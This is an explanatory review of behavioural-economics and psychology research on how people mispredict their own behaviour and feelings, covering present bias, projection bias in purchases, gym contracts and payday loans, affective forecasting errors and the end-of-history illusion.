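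To keep costs down, experimenters usually ask for many decisions and carry out only one, chosen at random. This may reduce present bias, since each decision is unlikely to take effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days in advance and once when the work was imminent. The workers showed far more present bias when their choice was certain to take effect. If other researchers confirm this, many published estimates of β are too close to 1. The estimates of β̂ may also be wrong, since people were predicting choices that would probably never be carried out.

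In a field experiment reported in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (2015), Acland and Levy paid students to use a gym for a few weeks and asked them to predict how often they would go after the payments stopped. The students greatly overestimated their attendance, which suggests naivety. They also failed to foresee that the paid visits would leave them with a habit, which is projection bias. Naivety raised their predictions and projection bias lowered them, so the gap between predicted and actual visits does not measure either error on its own.

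In the smartphone experiment reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid people to use social media less for a while, and use stayed lower after the payments ended. Participants underestimated how much they would use their phones, which the economists attribute to people being only partly aware of their self-control problems. Participants also seemed to give little thought to how their current use would strengthen the habit.

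### Demand for commitment

Economists often treat demand for commitment as evidence of sophistication, meaning awareness of one's own present bias. Carrera and colleagues (2022) tested this with contracts that penalised people for missing the gym. According to Cerrone and colleagues, the test showed that making people more aware of their present bias can reduce their demand for commitment, whereas the usual interpretation implies an increase.

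One explanation is that partly naive people accept commitments that are too weak, like the woman in the earlier gym example, whose penalty was too small to make her go. If she learned her true β, she would refuse the contract and be better off, so becoming more sophisticated would reduce her demand for commitment.

Other people may be confused, or may accept a contract just because someone offers it. Carrera and colleagues found that many of the people who took a contract to go to the gym more often also took one to go less often. No obvious belief about oneself would make both contracts worth taking, so at least some of the demand for these contracts must come from misunderstanding, carelessness or a wish to please the experimenter.

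Even people who understand the contract may want it when they expect to behave well without it. Cerrone and colleagues cite work by Toussaert, who found that people may remove a temptation they expect to resist, because resisting it takes effort.

Low demand for commitment is also ambiguous evidence. Laibson points out that firms sell very few explicit commitment products, and treats this as indirect evidence that people are naive. But a sophisticated person may refuse a commitment with a penalty because she might fall ill or have to work late, and would then pay the penalty for nothing. Asking people what they will do and checking whether they do it, as Augenblick and Rabin did, is safer. The questions still need care. Cerrone and colleagues criticise surveys that classify people as sophisticated if they predict that they will miss their ideal weight, since some of them may not care much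 about reaching it.

### Learning from experience

Experience does not seem to cure projection bias. People feel hunger every day, yet Read and van Leeuwen found a substantial error in how they predicted its effects, even in a situation deliberately chosen to be as ordinary as a trip to the snack machine. The executives in the mug experiment also mispredicted, although they had owned things all their lives.

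Loewenstein and Adler suggest two reasons why owners learn so little. First, people rarely have to give up an object soon after they get it, so they seldom notice how attached they have become. In an unpublished experiment by Kahneman and Loewenstein, owners ranked their object no higher than non-owners did, and became reluctant to part with it only when they had to trade it. Second, people tend to remember their old attitudes as similar to their present ones, so an owner may forget that she once thought a mug was worth $4 and not realize that owning it changed her mind.

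Faulty memory may also keep people naive about their self-control. A gym member who went once a week but remembers going twice has no reason to lower her forecast of future visits. Cerrone and colleagues cite a study by Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky that found that people who overestimated their past gym attendance were less aware of their present bias.

Experience can even make a prediction worse. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch asked some participants to guess how much work strangers who were not tired would do. The participants guessed once when they were fresh and again when they were tired. Their first guesses were accurate on average. By the second, they knew much more about the task, but they lowered their guesses by about 19 per cent and lost money as a result. In experiments on attention by Bronchetti, Magenheim and colleagues, participants undervalued help that would have made a task easier,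 and experience and feedback did not necessarily correct this.

Having no experience at all probably makes predictions worse. Read and van Leeuwen cite an experiment in which people who had never put a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. Trying it once would teach them a lot about cold water, but might not help them predict the pain accurately once their hand was warm again.

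Telling people directly about their errors seems more promising, since Carrera and colleagues made people more aware of their present bias. Fedyk's students could predict their classmates' lateness, so they might have predicted their own more accurately by assuming that they were like everyone else. This would not help with passing states, since Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's fresh participants were even worse at predicting a tired stranger than at predicting themselves. For those errors, it makes more sense to decide while in the state the decision is about, such as by ordering tomorrow's late-afternoon snack late this afternoon.

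The best of these experiments are strong evidence about what causes errors over minutes or weeks, but much weaker evidence about how well a thirty-year-old can predict her values at fifty. She has been hungry many times but has never been fifty, and experimenters can't assign her the illnesses, children and friends that may change what she cares about by then. We can't tell from an α estimated from snack choices whether she is worse at predicting such changes because they are unfamiliar, or better because she isn't in the grip of a craving when she thinks about them.

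## Evidence from purchases, gym memberships and loans

Experiments involve snacks, mugs and typing tasks. When people buy a car, join a gym or take out a loan, they spend far more of their own money and usually don't know that a researcher will study their decision. Transaction records cover thousands or millions of such decisions.

### Weather and what people buy

Someone who orders a winter jacket from a catalogue will receive it days later and may wear it for years. Its value to her depends on how cold the winters are where she lives, which she already roughly knows. She learns almost nothing about them from the temperature on the day she orders, so it should barely affect how much she thinks the jacket is worth.

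Under projection bias, the day's weather can change a shopper's decision about a jacket. Suppose the jacket will be worth $80 to her over its life, but would be worth $120 if every day were as cold as the day she orders it, and $60 if every day were mild. If her prediction gives equal weight to the jacket's actual value and its value if every day were like the present one, she predicts $100 on the cold day and orders it for $90. If it arrives on a mild day, she predicts $70 and sends it back.

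Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for this pattern in orders of cold-weather items. They estimate that a temperature 30°F (about 17°C) lower on the day of the order raises the probability of a return by 3.95 per cent. If this is a proportional increase, it is small. For example, returns would rise from 100 per 1,000 orders to about 104. But returns probably understate the number of mistakes, because sending a parcel back is a nuisance and some people keep items they don't want. Cold weather also often lasts until the parcel arrives, so the customer may not yet feel any differently about the item.

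An increase in orders on cold days would not have been enough to show that buyers were making a mistake. A cold morning may remind someone that her old coat has a torn lining, or prompt her to order today what she had planned to buy next week. Neither gives her a reason to return the new coat, so studying returns largely avoids this problem.

However, the mistake may be the return rather than the order. If the jacket in the example cost $75, the customer should keep it, but on a mild day she would predict that it was worth only $70 to her and send it back. To isolate the effect of order-day weather, researchers need to compare customers who had similar weather when they decided whether to keep the item.

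Even for a purchase as large as a car, buyers' choices depend heavily on the weather that day. In *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) found this for both convertibles and four-wheel-drive vehicles, using data on more than 40 million vehicle transactions. A sunny Saturday is one day out of the years a buyer will own a convertible, and a snowstorm this week is weak evidence of how often she will need four-wheel drive over the life of the car. An earlier version of the paper, *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, reported the same effect for black cars.

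Timing complicates this evidence more than it does the evidence from returned jackets. A man who has already decided to buy a convertible may go to the dealer on the first warm weekend of spring instead of the next one. Sales would jump that weekend without anyone having made a mistake. Researchers can check for this by following sales after the warm spell, because an equal dip should follow if the weather only brought purchases forward. Busse and colleagues conclude that the dependence on weather is inconsistent with classical utility theory, whereas a mere shift in timing would be consistent with it.

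In a study of four million house purchases, a swimming pool and central air conditioning added more to the price of a house when the buyer agreed to the purchase in summer than in winter. A winter buyer gets to use the pool for just as many summers, but waits a few months for the first. The price differences could partly reflect who buys in each season, since people who care a lot about pools may prefer to look at houses when they can see the pool in use.

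Even if sunny weather really increases convertible purchases, projection bias may not be the reason. Sunshine may draw a buyer's attention to the roof and away from the size of the boot, which economists call salience. Buyers can also learn more about a convertible from a test drive on a sunny day. Busse and colleagues dropped "projection bias" from the title of the published paper, which seems right because they have stronger evidence that the day's weather affects purchases of long-lasting goods than evidence of why it does.

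### Paying by the month at the gym

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs, using billing records and the cards that staff swiped at each visit. In two of the clubs, a member could pay $70 to $85 a month until she cancelled, pay ten times the monthly fee for a year's membership, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100.

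To compare these prices fairly, DellaVigna and Malmendier focused on members whose employers did not subsidise their membership. The 866 who started with a monthly contract paid an average of $75.26 a month in their first six months and went 4.36 times a month, so they paid $17.27 per visit when they could have paid $10. About 80 per cent would have saved money by paying for the same visits individually. Those who joined early in the study spent an average of $1,423 over their whole membership, $614 more than they would have spent paying per visit.

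Monthly members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between their last visit and the end of their contract, which cost them $187. Members who started on a monthly contract had paid extra for the right to cancel at any time, yet they were 17 per cent more likely to be enrolled after 14 months than those who had committed to a year.

DellaVigna and Malmendier think the best explanation is that members overestimated both how often they would go and how soon they would cancel. To check the first part, they surveyed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall. Gym users expected to go 9.50 times the following month, while members in the New England records went an average of 4.17 times a month. This comparison is weak because the survey and the records covered different people. Acland and Levy's experiment provides better evidence that gym users overestimate their attendance,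 because the students in it predicted their own visits and then fell well short.

A sophisticated person might also choose a flat fee, because making each further visit free makes it easier to go, but she should not then take months to cancel. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that a sophisticated member with a β of 0.8 who rarely attends would delay cancelling by about 5 days on average, whereas a naive member with a β of 0.7 would delay by more than 60 days, which is roughly the delay found in the records. Members who paid more per visit also tended to wait longer to cancel, as one would expect if the same error caused both.

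Sales staff may also have pushed the monthly contract or failed to mention the pass. DellaVigna and Malmendier therefore looked at members of one health insurer, who could choose between 20 per cent off a flat-rate contract and paying $6 per visit. The insurer listed both options, so anyone claiming the discount should have known about them. Those who chose the monthly contract still paid $10.31 per visit over their first six months. This rules out ignorance of the cheaper option as an explanation, but not pressure from sales staff.

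Some people may like flat fees. In the mall survey, DellaVigna and Malmendier asked people to suppose they expected to go to the gym five times a month. Thirty chose the ten-visit pass, but 18 chose the $70 monthly contract, which would cost them $20 a month more. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that part of the overpayment did not come from mistaken forecasts.

### Predicting the next payday loan

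A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday. Lenders usually charge $15 per $100 borrowed for two weeks, an annual rate of 391 per cent. More than 80 per cent of payday loans in the United States in 2011 and 2012 were followed by another within 30 days. Critics say lenders trap people who expect to repay quickly.

*Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares borrowers' predictions with what they later did. In early 2019, the researchers surveyed customers at 41 branches of a large lender in Indiana, asking how likely they were to take out another payday loan from any lender in the next eight weeks. They then checked a state database that records every payday loan. Borrowers put the probability at 70 per cent on average, and 74 per cent of those who received no reward for staying out of debt borrowed again.

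Before releasing the results, Allcott and colleagues asked 103 specialists in payday lending and behavioural economics to predict them. On average, they expected borrowers to be too optimistic by 30 percentage points, but the actual figure was 4.

Accuracy differed greatly by experience, which the average does not show. People who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their probability of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. More experienced borrowers were correct on average, though individuals among them may still have been wrong.

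The borrowers could predict accurately and still have a self-control problem. Allcott and colleagues offered them a choice between a sure sum and $100 paid only if they took out no payday loan for eight weeks. Consider a borrower who expects the $100 offer to reduce her chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 per cent. Her 50 per cent chance of collecting the $100 is worth $50, but she gives up some useful borrowing, at a cost of about $10. If she is indifferent to risk and has no present bias, she should value the offer at about $40.

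Borrowers valued the offer about 30 per cent more highly than this reasoning implies, even though they disliked risk. Allcott and colleagues infer that borrowers wanted help to avoid borrowing. The researchers estimate an average β of 0.74 to 0.83 and a β̂, the β that borrowers expected to have, of 0.76 to 0.87. By these estimates, the typical borrower is present-biased and knows it. The survey described the offer as "extra motivation to stay debt-free", which may have made it more attractive, but borrowers had predicted their behaviour before they saw this wording.

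The sample was selective. Of the 13,191 people who took out loans on survey days, 2,122 completed the survey, and 1,205 of those passed the checks for attention and consistent answers. They resembled the lender's other customers in income and loan size, but people who answer a survey carefully may also keep better track of their debts.

### Why borrowers predicted better than gym members

Allcott and colleagues suggest that borrowers predict well because the stakes are high, the feedback is clear and they have many chances to learn.

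High stakes alone do not make people's predictions accurate. New borrowers face the same charges as regular ones and still mispredict by 20 points. The sums are also not very different from those at the gym. The lender charged Indiana's maximum rates, so the average loan of $373 costs about $53 in interest each time, while an unsubsidised gym member pays about $80 a month. The loan probably matters more to the borrower, since these borrowers earned about $34,000 a year and had to find the whole $373 as well as the interest. That may help them learn faster, but they evidently still need experience to predict accurately.

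New and regular borrowers may differ because people learn from experience, or because those who repay quickly and stay out of debt are no longer borrowing when the survey is done. Allcott and colleagues compared different borrowers at one time and did not follow the same borrowers as they gained experience. A study by Bertrand and Morse gives some support to the learning explanation. They told first-time borrowers about the fees and the likelihood of repeat borrowing, and the borrowers then borrowed less.

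Experience did not have the same effect on the monthly gym members. DellaVigna and Malmendier report how much unsubsidised members who stayed enrolled paid per visit over time.

| Contract at the start | Period | Visits per month | Price per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Months 1–6 | 4.36 | $17.27 |
| Monthly | Months 7–12 | 3.63 | $22.56 |
| Monthly | Months 13–18 | 3.89 | $20.88 |
| Monthly | Months 19–24 | 3.97 | $20.59 |
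| Annual | Year 1 | 4.36 | $15.22 |
| Annual | Year 2 | 5.98 | $11.32 |

Monthly members were still paying about $20 per visit in their second year. Annual members who stayed for a second year went more often than the original group had in its first, because many who rarely went had left. The second-year group has only 35 people, but the same pattern appears when subsidised members are included. Annual members evidently learned how little they used the gym. Monthly members had as much opportunity to learn this, but they had to cancel to leave, and someone who overestimates her self-control can know that she never goes and still believe that she will cancel next week.

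This makes feedback the most convincing of the three explanations, provided that it comes with a decision. Borrowers in Indiana have to repay a loan in full before they take out another, rather than rolling it over, so they are likely to remember each repeat loan. Nothing marks a missed gym visit, and the club collects the fee automatically. Members with an annual contract have to decide once a year whether to renew, and the club sends them a reminder a month before the contract expires.

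The two studies also asked for different predictions. Gym users had to predict how many times they would visit, while borrowers had to predict only whether they would borrow at all in eight weeks. A regular borrower could correctly answer yes and still underestimate how many loans she would take out. If Allcott and colleagues had asked for a number of loans, the borrowers might have looked less accurate.

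### Inferring a forecast from a choice

An economist who uses a transaction record to infer what a person expected has to assume something about what she wanted, and the conclusions can depend heavily on that assumption. For example, DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that someone who saw only the gym contracts, and assumed that members predicted their own attendance correctly, would conclude that monthly members went at least twice a week. That person would then exaggerate how much gym membership improves people's health.

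Adding records of later behaviour reduces the problem but does not remove it. Skiba and Tobacman studied payday borrowers who renewed their loans many times and then defaulted. In their model, only naive people do this, because sophisticated ones would default earlier and save the interest. Allcott and colleagues, citing Heidhues and Strack, object that someone with no present bias might renew repeatedly in the hope of receiving a large payment, then default when it doesn't arrive. Heidhues and Strack prove that any timing of such choices could come from someone with perfectly consistent preferences, given some pattern of unobserved shocks. Their result also weakens DellaVigna and Malmendier's argument from slow gym cancellations, which relies on an assumption about how the hassle of cancelling varies from day to day.

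The specialists' guesses about borrowers show that behaviour alone can be a misleading guide to what people expected. The specialists knew that most payday borrowers took out another loan, and wrongly inferred that they had not expected to. Researchers can avoid this mistake by asking people for their predictions, but rewarding accuracy is as problematic here as in the experiments on work. Allcott and colleagues did not pay for correct predictions, because a borrower who wanted to borrow less could deliberately state a low probability of borrowing again so that the reward would give her a reason not to.

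## Studies that compare predicted feelings with later feelings

Researchers could check Indiana borrowers' predictions about their next loan against a state database, but no such record exists for feelings. To check an affective forecast, psychologists usually have to ask people before an event how they expect to feel, then ask them afterward how they do feel.

### Predict, wait, report

In the standard design, a researcher asks people to imagine an event, such as their team losing on Saturday, and to rate how happy they would be in general a few days later. When that time comes, she asks how happy they are in general, without mentioning the game. If fans of the losing team predicted 3 out of 9 and report 6, they overestimated the effect of the defeat by 3 points.

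In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues compared predicted and reported feelings in six studies, which covered the end of a romance, failure to get tenure (a permanent university post), an election defeat, an unflattering personality assessment, a newspaper story about a child's death, and rejection by an employer. They concluded that people overestimate how long such events will upset them. In 2000 Wilson and colleagues found that college football fans similarly overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness.

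These errors are fairly large. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) calculated effect sizes for both papers by dividing the gap between predicted and reported feelings by the spread of people's ratings. Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect sizes were 0.71 and 1.10 in the football studies. They were between 0.46 and 1.06 in five of the six studies by Gilbert and colleagues, and −0.10, which is close to no bias, in the other.

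Following people until an event happens takes time, so researchers sometimes ask one group to predict their feelings and another to report them. In the newspaper experiment, some people read a summary of the story and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, while others read the whole story and rated how they felt. Comparing different groups is more likely to mislead in studies of break-ups, because people whose relationships have ended may have cared less about their partners than people who are still together. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) ran two studies that compared different people and a third that followed the same people over time. They found that people were generally poor at predicting how happy they would be after starting or ending a relationship.

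### Why people overestimate

In a 2005 review, Wilson and Gilbert name focalism as one of two causes of the impact bias. Focalism is the tendency to underestimate how much other events will influence one's thoughts and feelings. For example, a fan who imagines a defeat thinks about the final score and overlooks other things that will soon occupy him, such as a chemistry test or a quarrel with his flatmate.

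The football studies support this explanation. Fans expected to think about the game more than they did, and this accounted statistically for much of their error. Wilson and colleagues had some students write down how much time they would spend on classes, meals, friends and other activities in the days after the game. These students then made less extreme forecasts, though they still overestimated the game's effect on their feelings. Since the exercise gave them no new information about football or their own feelings, it probably worked by drawing their attention to the rest of their lives.

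The other cause is that people don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happens to them, which speeds their recovery. Gilbert and colleagues call the mental processes that soften bad feelings the "psychological immune system", and the failure to foresee their effect "immune neglect". A lecturer who is refused tenure may decide within a few months that she never liked the department, but she cannot imagine thinking so while she is waiting for the decision. People with a serious illness may likewise be surprised that they adapt to it. Gilbert and colleagues report that participants did not distinguish situations where these processes were likely to help from those where they were not.

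Focalism can lead people to overestimate the effect of both good and bad events, whereas immune neglect mainly concerns bad ones. The two causes also need different remedies. Filling in a diary for the coming week may help the lecturer remember that she has other things to do, but it won't help her predict how she will come to see the rejection.

### Feelings about an event and feelings in general

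Levine and colleagues argue that the standard design exaggerates the bias. If a researcher asks people how happy they will be if their candidate wins, most people will assume that the question is about the win. If the researcher later asks how happy they are without mentioning the election, the study is comparing answers to two different questions.

To test this, Levine and colleagues surveyed undergraduates in California, Texas and Washington, DC, about three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election and again one to three days after it. They analysed the answers of 394 students who had a clear preference, 238 for Barack Obama and 156 for John McCain. In the first survey, half the students predicted how happy they would feel "in general" if Obama won, and the other half predicted how happy they would feel about his victory. In the second, Levine and colleagues again assigned students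 at random to one of the two questions. All ratings used a scale from 1 to 9.

The wording made almost no difference to the forecasts but a large difference to the later reports. Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 for their general happiness and 7.50 for their feelings about the victory, while McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06. Among students who reported their general happiness, both camps felt less extreme than they had predicted (effect sizes of 0.48 for Obama's supporters and 1.44 for McCain's). Among those who reported their feelings about the victory, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than predicted.

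The correlation between students' forecasts and their later reports was 0.89 when they reported their feelings about Obama's victory and 0.30 when they reported their general happiness. The first figure overstates how accurate the students were because it combines supporters of both candidates. Much of it must come from Obama's supporters knowing they would be pleased and McCain's supporters knowing they would not.

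Levine and colleagues tested whether people misread the question about their happiness in general. They asked 200 students to predict how happy they would be three days after the next election if their candidate won, and then asked how they had understood the question. Of the students asked about their happiness in general, 75 per cent said they had thought it meant how they would feel when the result came to mind. These students predicted an average happiness of 7.74, compared with 7.04 among those who had understood the question correctly.

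Levine and colleagues then tried to correct the misreading in a study of 181 students who were about to take a psychology exam. All of them predicted their general happiness in the week after they received a grade that was lower than, the same as, or higher than they expected. Half first answered two other questions, about how happy they would be with the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. Because they had just rated their feelings about the grade, they were less likely to think that the general question was about those feelings too.

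Most students did worse than they expected. Students asked only the general question predicted 4.42 and later reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. Those also asked the two extra questions predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error of 0.63. This second group was also accurate on average about the grade, predicting 4.34 and reporting 4.04.

However, the students' forecasts about the grade only moderately predicted which students would feel better or worse than others, with a correlation of 0.31. Levine and colleagues point out that "lower than expected" covers any grade from slightly disappointing to failing, and that students made a single forecast for that whole range.

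### The dispute over the meta-analysis

Levine and colleagues also did a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 9,870 participants. They sorted the studies by whether people reported their feelings in general or about the event, and whether they did so immediately or after a delay. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert replied that this analysis had left out contrary studies, classified and coded others wrongly, and mixed in experiments designed to reduce the bias. They recalculated two of the four effect sizes.

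| What people reported | Effect size in Levine and colleagues | Recalculated by Wilson and Gilbert |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general, after a delay | 0.80 | – |
| Feelings in general, immediately | 0.16 | – |
| Feelings about the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Feelings about the event, immediately | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies |

In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine and colleagues defend their coding and note that the bias is largest for general feelings after a delay, even with the changes Wilson and Gilbert wanted. This is a narrower claim than saying people accurately predict their feelings about events. Each of the two recalculated figures depends on only seven studies, and there may still be a moderate bias even if the average is not reliably different from zero.

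One disagreement was about the meaning of "immediately". Wilson and Gilbert objected that Levine and colleagues had counted a two-minute pause, or a few unrelated questions, as a delay, although people would surely still be thinking about the event. Levine and colleagues tested this with a story about a child's death. People who had read only a summary predicted how bad they would feel, averaging 4.92 out of 9. Actual ratings averaged 4.33 among people who gave them straight after reading the whole story, 3.41 among those who first answered questions about how well written and absorbing it was, and 2.93 among those who first watched a neutral two-minute video.

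The experiment supports treating short pauses as delays and shows that a forecast can quickly become inaccurate. The gap of 0.59 points immediately after reading was not statistically significant, but with an effect size of 0.29, a small overestimate is possible even then.

Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that focalism could explain why students misread the question, since people who expect an event to affect them strongly may assume that the researcher is asking about it. But Levine and colleagues found that students who cared more about the election were not significantly more likely to misread the question.

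Another objection was that the two extra questions in the exam study might have reduced focalism rather than clarified what students were being asked. Levine and colleagues answer that both questions were about the grade, and that students who received them did not expect to think about it any less. But another of their results suggests that the questions did more than correct a misreading. In a follow-up with 163 students, the extra questions raised predicted happiness after a poor grade from 3.48 to 4.94. In the original analysis, a change in how students understood the question accounted for only 0.14 points of this rise. The true share may be larger, because asking students to choose between two interpretations is a crude measure, but misreading probably explains only part of the bias.

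Whether the remaining error matters depends on the decision. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries a few months before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Their everyday feelings were no different afterwards, but when asked about the attacks they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. Levine and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to act on such intense feelings, even if they are infrequent. A parent whose child has died may grieve intensely only when something reminds her of the death, but she still has good reason to keep her other children safe. The argument is weaker for buying a house or negotiating a salary, which people do largely to improve their ordinary days. Someone may correctly predict how pleased she will be whenever she thinks about her new kitchen, but still pay too much for it if she rarely thinks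 about it.

### Predicting who will feel worse

Mathieu and Gosling reanalysed the raw data from 11 articles, which covered 16 studies and 1,074 people. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they included only studies in which the same people predicted and later reported their feelings about the same event. They confirmed that people's predictions are inaccurate in absolute terms, but found that people are better at predicting how their feelings will compare with other people's. Levine and colleagues give the average correlation between predicted and later feelings as 0.28.

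A correlation of 0.28 between predicted and later feelings is only slightly better than guessing. If ratings follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, the one with the higher forecast will later report the higher rating about 59 per cent of the time. If the HIV clinic in Gosling's example assigned counsellors by clients' forecasts, it would do better than chance but would often send them to the wrong people. It is also hard to say that people are better at predicting rankings than levels, because a correlation and an average error are not on a common scale.

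People may misjudge how their feelings will compare with other people's because they overlook their own temperament. Tomlinson and colleagues measured anxious attachment, a tendency to worry about being unloved or abandoned. Anxiously attached people were less happy than others after starting a relationship, but had not predicted this. The results for break-ups were similar but less consistent.

### Ordinary days and weeks

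Most forecasts that people act on concern the next few days rather than rare events such as elections and break-ups. Moeck and colleagues followed 209 people in Australia for seven days. Participants predicted their feelings for the week at the start and recalled them at the end. Each evening, they also recalled their feelings from that day and predicted those for the next. Their phones prompted them nine times a day to rate their current feelings, which produced 9,251 ratings. Participants rated positive feelings, including excitement and calm, and negative ones, including sadness and anxiety, from 0 to 100.

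| Forecast | Predicted | Average of ratings in the moment | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings, next day | 46.6 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
| Negative feelings, next day | 29.5 | 23.7 | 29.5 |
| Positive feelings, next week | 46.7 | 43.4 | 48.9 |
| Negative feelings, next week | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.6 |

The average errors for the next day were small. People overestimated their positive feelings by 2 to 3 points. They overestimated their negative feelings by nearly 6 points compared with ratings in the moment, but their predictions almost exactly matched their evening recollections. They made a larger error about negative feelings over the week, overestimating them by 16 points compared with ratings in the moment and by 8 compared with recollection. Moeck and colleagues added these comparisons of predicted and reported levels after registering their plan.

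Individual forecasts were further off than these averages suggest. The spread of the ratings implies that a typical next-day forecast was roughly 10 points above or below the evening rating.

People's forecasts distinguished better days from worse ones. When people predicted 10 points more positive feeling than usual for the next day, they reported about 3 points more than usual. This held after Moeck and colleagues controlled for how people felt on the day of the forecast, so they were not just projecting their present mood onto tomorrow. The within-person correlation between predicted and reported feelings was roughly 0.3, close to what Mathieu and Gosling found across people. The forecasts were much better at distinguishing people who generally felt good from those who generally felt bad. A person whose daily forecasts averaged 10 points higher than someone else's reported 8 to 9 points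 more on average.

The single forecast for the week was less informative. It predicted ratings in the moment fairly well but was almost unrelated to what people recalled at the end. Moeck and colleagues suggest this may be because a programming error reduced the comparison to 157 people. A smaller sample makes an estimate less precise but does not normally push it towards zero, so another study should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

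In Moeck and colleagues' second study, 69 local college students and Stanford University alumni predicted their feelings every morning for two weeks about the event they least looked forward to that day. Every evening, they reported how they had felt. On a scale from 1 to 5, they predicted negative feelings of 1.86 and reported 1.71, and they predicted positive feelings of 1.59 and reported 1.76. Moeck and colleagues call these errors small, which is true on a five-point scale, but because 1 means no feeling at all, people expected about a fifth more negative feeling than they had. The errors for boredom and anxiety were about twice as large as the overall error, while people predicted sadness and disgust accurately on average.

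### Why the measure changes the verdict

People in the Australian study recalled their days as worse than they had rated them at the time, so their forecasts of negative feelings looked accurate when compared with their recollections but nearly 6 points too high when compared with their ratings at the time. They recalled the whole week as having more positive and more negative feeling than they had reported in the moment. In an earlier study of students on holiday, predicted and remembered feelings were also both stronger than feelings during the trip.

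This fits Moeck and colleagues' suggestion that forecasts and recollections both draw on memory. Someone predicting how her week will feel probably thinks of Wednesday's deadline and Saturday's party, and on Sunday evening she remembers the same two events. Ratings she gives during the week also reflect the hours she spends on the bus and doing the dishes. Her forecast can therefore match how she later describes the week even if it doesn't match how she felt during it.

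Moeck and colleagues recommend measuring how people feel during an event by asking them at the time. But participants answered about 71 per cent of the prompts, and they may have ignored their phones when they were most excited or upset, which would make their feelings look steadier than they were. Memories of an event may also predict some decisions better than ratings made at the time, such as whether someone will want to take the same holiday again.

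### When people overpredict, underpredict and get it right

People most reliably overestimate how intensely they will feel when they imagine a bad event and later report their general mood. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, list recent studies of how intensely people expect to feel. Of the 21 results for negative feelings, 16 are overestimates and 2 are underestimates. The 17 results for positive feelings include 6 overestimates and 6 underestimates. The list is selective and gives every study equal weight, but the pattern for negative feelings is clear.

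The list mixes good and bad events, so the even split for positive feelings does not show that people predict them without bias. In one election study, the winning side overestimated its positive feelings and underestimated its negative ones, and the losing side did the reverse. Both sides expected the result to affect them more than it did. People in Moeck and colleagues' second study made the same kind of error when they underestimated how much they would enjoy events they were dreading.

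Buechel and colleagues proposed that people are most likely to overestimate their reaction to an event when it is probable, close in time and expected to have a large effect. Moeck and colleagues based their predictions on this theory. The results for dreaded events fit it, but they do not test the part about pleasant events. When people predict their feelings over a whole day or week, which contains good and bad events, they usually overestimate both good and bad feelings. This is not certain, because one two-week study found that people underestimated both.

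People also sometimes underestimate how strongly an event will affect their feelings. Moeck and colleagues cite studies in which people underestimated how much they would enjoy talking to strangers and how bad they would feel if others excluded them. In both cases, people may misjudge what the encounter will be like, for example by assuming that a stranger on a train does not want to talk.

People are most accurate when they predict how they will feel about a specific event while they are thinking about it, or how they will remember the next day. Based on this evidence, the lecturer waiting for her tenure decision will probably predict fairly accurately how much a rejection will hurt whenever she thinks about it, but she will probably overestimate how many of her ordinary days it will spoil.

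## Surveys of expected and remembered personal change

Checking how well people predict their future values can take decades. Quoidbach and colleagues avoided the wait by comparing how much people expected to change with how much people remembered changing. They concluded that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change, which they called the end-of-history illusion.

### Personality, values, favourites and a concert

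Quoidbach and colleagues recruited nearly all of their more than 19,000 participants through the website of *Leurs Secrets du Bonheur* ("Their Secrets of Happiness"), a programme on the French television channel France 2. Participants were unpaid but received feedback about their wellbeing. More than 80 per cent were women, though men showed the illusion too. People who visit a website about happiness may be unusually interested in changing themselves, so the amounts of change they reported may not be typical.

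In the largest survey, Quoidbach and colleagues had 7,519 people aged 18 to 68 complete a ten-item questionnaire on five broad personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Participants then completed it again, randomly assigned to answer either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The researchers measured change as the difference between the two sets of ratings, ignoring its direction.

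"The End of History Illusion" compared how much people expected to change over the next ten years with how much people ten years older remembered changing over the past ten, so that both answers covered the same ten years of life. Comparing people of the same age would have been misleading because personality becomes more stable as people get older. A thirty-year-old who remembers changing a lot in her twenties may be right to expect less change in her thirties. If both groups are accurate and the two generations change at the same rate, the predicted and remembered amounts should match. But the younger group consistently predicted less change than the older group remembered.

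Another 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values, including success, security and pleasure. In a survey of preferences, 7,130 people named their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and their best friend. They then said whether each had been different ten years earlier or would be different ten years later. The effect sizes below are approximate conversions of the published regression coefficients, calculated as if equal numbers of people looked back and ahead.

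| Survey | Participants | Coefficient | Approximate effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | −0.14 | 0.3 |
| Values | 2,717 | −0.46 | 1.0 |
| Preferences | 7,130 | −0.19 | 0.4 |

The gap between expected and remembered change was large for values but much smaller for personality and preferences. The gap for values and preferences narrowed with age but was still present among people over 50.

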